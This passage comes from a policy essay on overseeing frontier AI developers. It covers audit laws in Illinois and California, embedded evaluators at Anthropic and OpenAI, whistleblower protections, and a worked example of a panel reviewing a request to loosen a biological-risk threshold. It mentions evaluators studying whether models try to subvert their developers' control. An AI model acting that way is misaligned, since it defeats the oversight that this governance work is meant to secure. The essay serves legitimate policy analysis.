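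The auditor is allowed to see everything it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer picks and pays the auditor, and is allowed to forbid it to take notes.

The audit covers compliance and internal controls, not whether the thresholds are strict enough. If a developer weakened its framework in June, explained the change publicly and met the weaker terms in July, it would probably pass. However, Latham & Watkins suggest that a developer's internal controls could include a procedure for changing its framework. An auditor that agreed could ask how the June decision was made.

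The law also lets developers comply with a federal rule instead, if a state agency considers that rule's requirements, including its audits, "substantially equivalent" or stricter. The agency could weaken the audit without any change to the act by interpreting "substantially equivalent" loosely. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the whistleblower rules and a duty to file a disclosure statement begin on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

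From 2029, a California law will allow only people on a public register to conduct certain AI audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone will be able to report a registered auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register. The law does not itself require developers to hire an auditor. Governor Newsom signed it together with SB 813, which CIO Dive reports establishes how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law.

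AB 1405 became looser while it was still a bill. An earlier draft would have started in 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, though it adds a general ban on ties that would impair their independence. An auditor who hopes to join the company after the audit therefore still has a reason to be lenient.

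### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face breach, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company and can follow a model throughout its development. If their access is wide enough, they can also notice when the company swaps a test or adopts a private interpretation of a rule.

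In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up the right to block their publications, but it can ask them to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data. METR may describe any removals and disagree with them publicly.

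METR's earlier 11-week investigation at Anthropic is the best evidence that inside access matters for thresholds. Its estimates depended on unreleased models. Five days after METR published them, Anthropic declared that its threshold for AI research had been met, though the timing alone does not prove that METR caused the decision.

OpenAI announced its own, narrower programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. As described, none of these assignments covers how OpenAI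 interprets its Preparedness Framework or whether the company follows it.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, one of the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

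*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms, under which Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but concluded that it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. For detecting drift, the limits on conversations are probably the worst part, because private interpretations and waivers often exist only in what staff tell each other.

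### Staff who report a change

Anthropic lets staff anonymously report possible breaches of its policy. At least one executive who receives these reports must not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer, and if a report concerns that officer, a board member must be able to receive it. The board gets a quarterly update on the reports, including unfounded ones.

OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva, two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators may learn less from OpenAI's staff, whichever side is right about the dismissals.

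California's SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people employees may safely report to, so an employee who tells an evaluator about a secret waiver may have no protection under that law. Legislators could fix this by adding approved evaluators to the list.

Court cases may eventually provide more records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. If the case gets far enough that the parties must hand over documents, it could produce internal records like those investigators obtained from NASA and Boeing.

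### What was in force by December 2026

Few of these controls had legal force by then, and most of the inside access depended on companies' consent.

| Control | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reasons for framework changes | In force in California and, for signatories, under the EU's code; New York follows in January 2027 and Illinois in 2028 |
| Register of interpretations and waivers | Partial and voluntary, in Anthropic's Risk Reports |
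| Compute filings | In force in the EU above 10^25 FLOP, without running logs |
| Tests fixed in advance | Voluntary at OpenAI, as one kind of evidence |
| Version-in-force rule, approval only for loosening, expiring waivers | In none of the AI laws or company frameworks covered here |
| Legal minimums | General duties in the EU; no minimum for developers' thresholds in California or New York |
| External review | Voluntary at Anthropic |
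| Annual audits | Enacted in Illinois, starting in 2028 |
| Register of auditors | Enacted in California, due by 2029 |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary; METR working at Anthropic, pilots agreed at OpenAI |
| Protection for staff who report | In force in California; Illinois follows in January 2027 |

### A request to narrow a biological threshold

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in six weeks. Its framework requires strong protections for any model that gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. The developer wants to narrow this requirement to models that let such people complete the whole process without an expert, arguing that competitors' models already give partial help. An independent panel must approve any loosening, and a version-in-force rule applies.

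On day 1, the developer files a marked-up text showing the proposed changes, its reasons for them, the planned release date, and a list of affected models. It also submits all relevant test results, including those that weaken its case. The panel publishes the request within two days and invites comments for 30 days.

By day 10, the panel applies both wordings to the same results. In the main trial, 60 people attempted a harmless stand-in task with five stages. Half used the model and half used only the internet.

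| | Current wording | Proposed wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mark for crossing | Model users complete at least 1.5 times as many stages as the others | At least 20% of model users complete all five stages |
| Result | 3.2 stages on average against 1.9, or about 1.7 times as many | 3 of 30, or 10% |
| Crossed? | Yes | Apparently not |

The change would therefore remove protections from this model. The developer also chose the 20% mark after it had the results, so the panel asks experts who have not seen those results where they would set the mark.

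Even if they agree on 20%, the trial is too small. With 3 successes among 30 people, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 27%, so the model might well exceed the new threshold. If 10 of 100 people had succeeded, the upper end would be about 18%, which is below 20%. A developer that must rule out that the model has crossed the threshold would have to protect this model under either wording.

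On day 35, the panel decides separately whether the new wording is better and whether it should apply to this model. It might accept the new wording for future training runs once a larger trial supports it, but the current wording still applies to the model awaiting release. The panel also checks the claim about competitors, but gives it limited weight because each competitor could make the same claim.

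On day 37, the panel publishes both wordings, the marks, the results, its reasons and any dissent. It leaves out the details of the task and the stages at which people failed, because these could help someone build a weapon. The regulator keeps the full record.

The developer has until day 51 to appeal to a separate body, which checks whether the panel ignored evidence or broke its own rules. If the panel had approved the change, employees and outside experts could have appealed too. The current wording stays in force during the appeal, even after the release date, day 42, has passed.

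The developer can still release on time if the model has the protections that the current wording requires. If those protections are not ready, the developer can ask for a waiver that covers only this model, limits access to vetted customers and expires after, say, 60 days. Under California's law in December 2026, the developer could have adopted the new wording itself on day 1 and would have had 30 days to publish it with a justification.

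### What the controls cost

If the developer in the example is right about its threshold, the panel would delay a useful model or make the company pay for protections the model does not need. A frozen rule can also harm safety. Anthropic found that its three-month testing deadline led to rushed tests, and a strict version-in-force rule would have kept that deadline in place for any model already in training. A fast track for changing rules that make a model less safe would help, provided the developer has to prove the harm to someone independent.

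Requiring a panel's permission to weaken a threshold gives developers a reason to start with a lenient one, or a vague one that they can interpret as they like. Legal minimums limit how lenient a threshold can be, and a register makes vague thresholds harder to exploit because it records each convenient interpretation. Developers could also label a new limit provisional and set a date for confirming or changing it, well before they expect any model to approach the limit.

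Companies cannot disclose everything because, as Anthropic points out, some information about its safety work would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. But a redaction can just as easily hide the loosening of a limit, so someone outside the company should see the complete text. Illinois goes too far in protecting companies, because its audit provisions entitle even the attorney general only to a redacted copy of the report.

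The hardest problem is reviewers' dependence on developers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly to work as an embedded evaluator, although the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against such ties. A reviewer that hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee for the current review is fixed.

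A state could reduce this dependence by choosing the auditors itself and paying them from a levy on developers. Illinois already plans to charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its law. Qualified auditors would still be scarce. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first, since financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers often lack auditing experience. Stricter independence rules would reduce the number further until more people had trained for the work.
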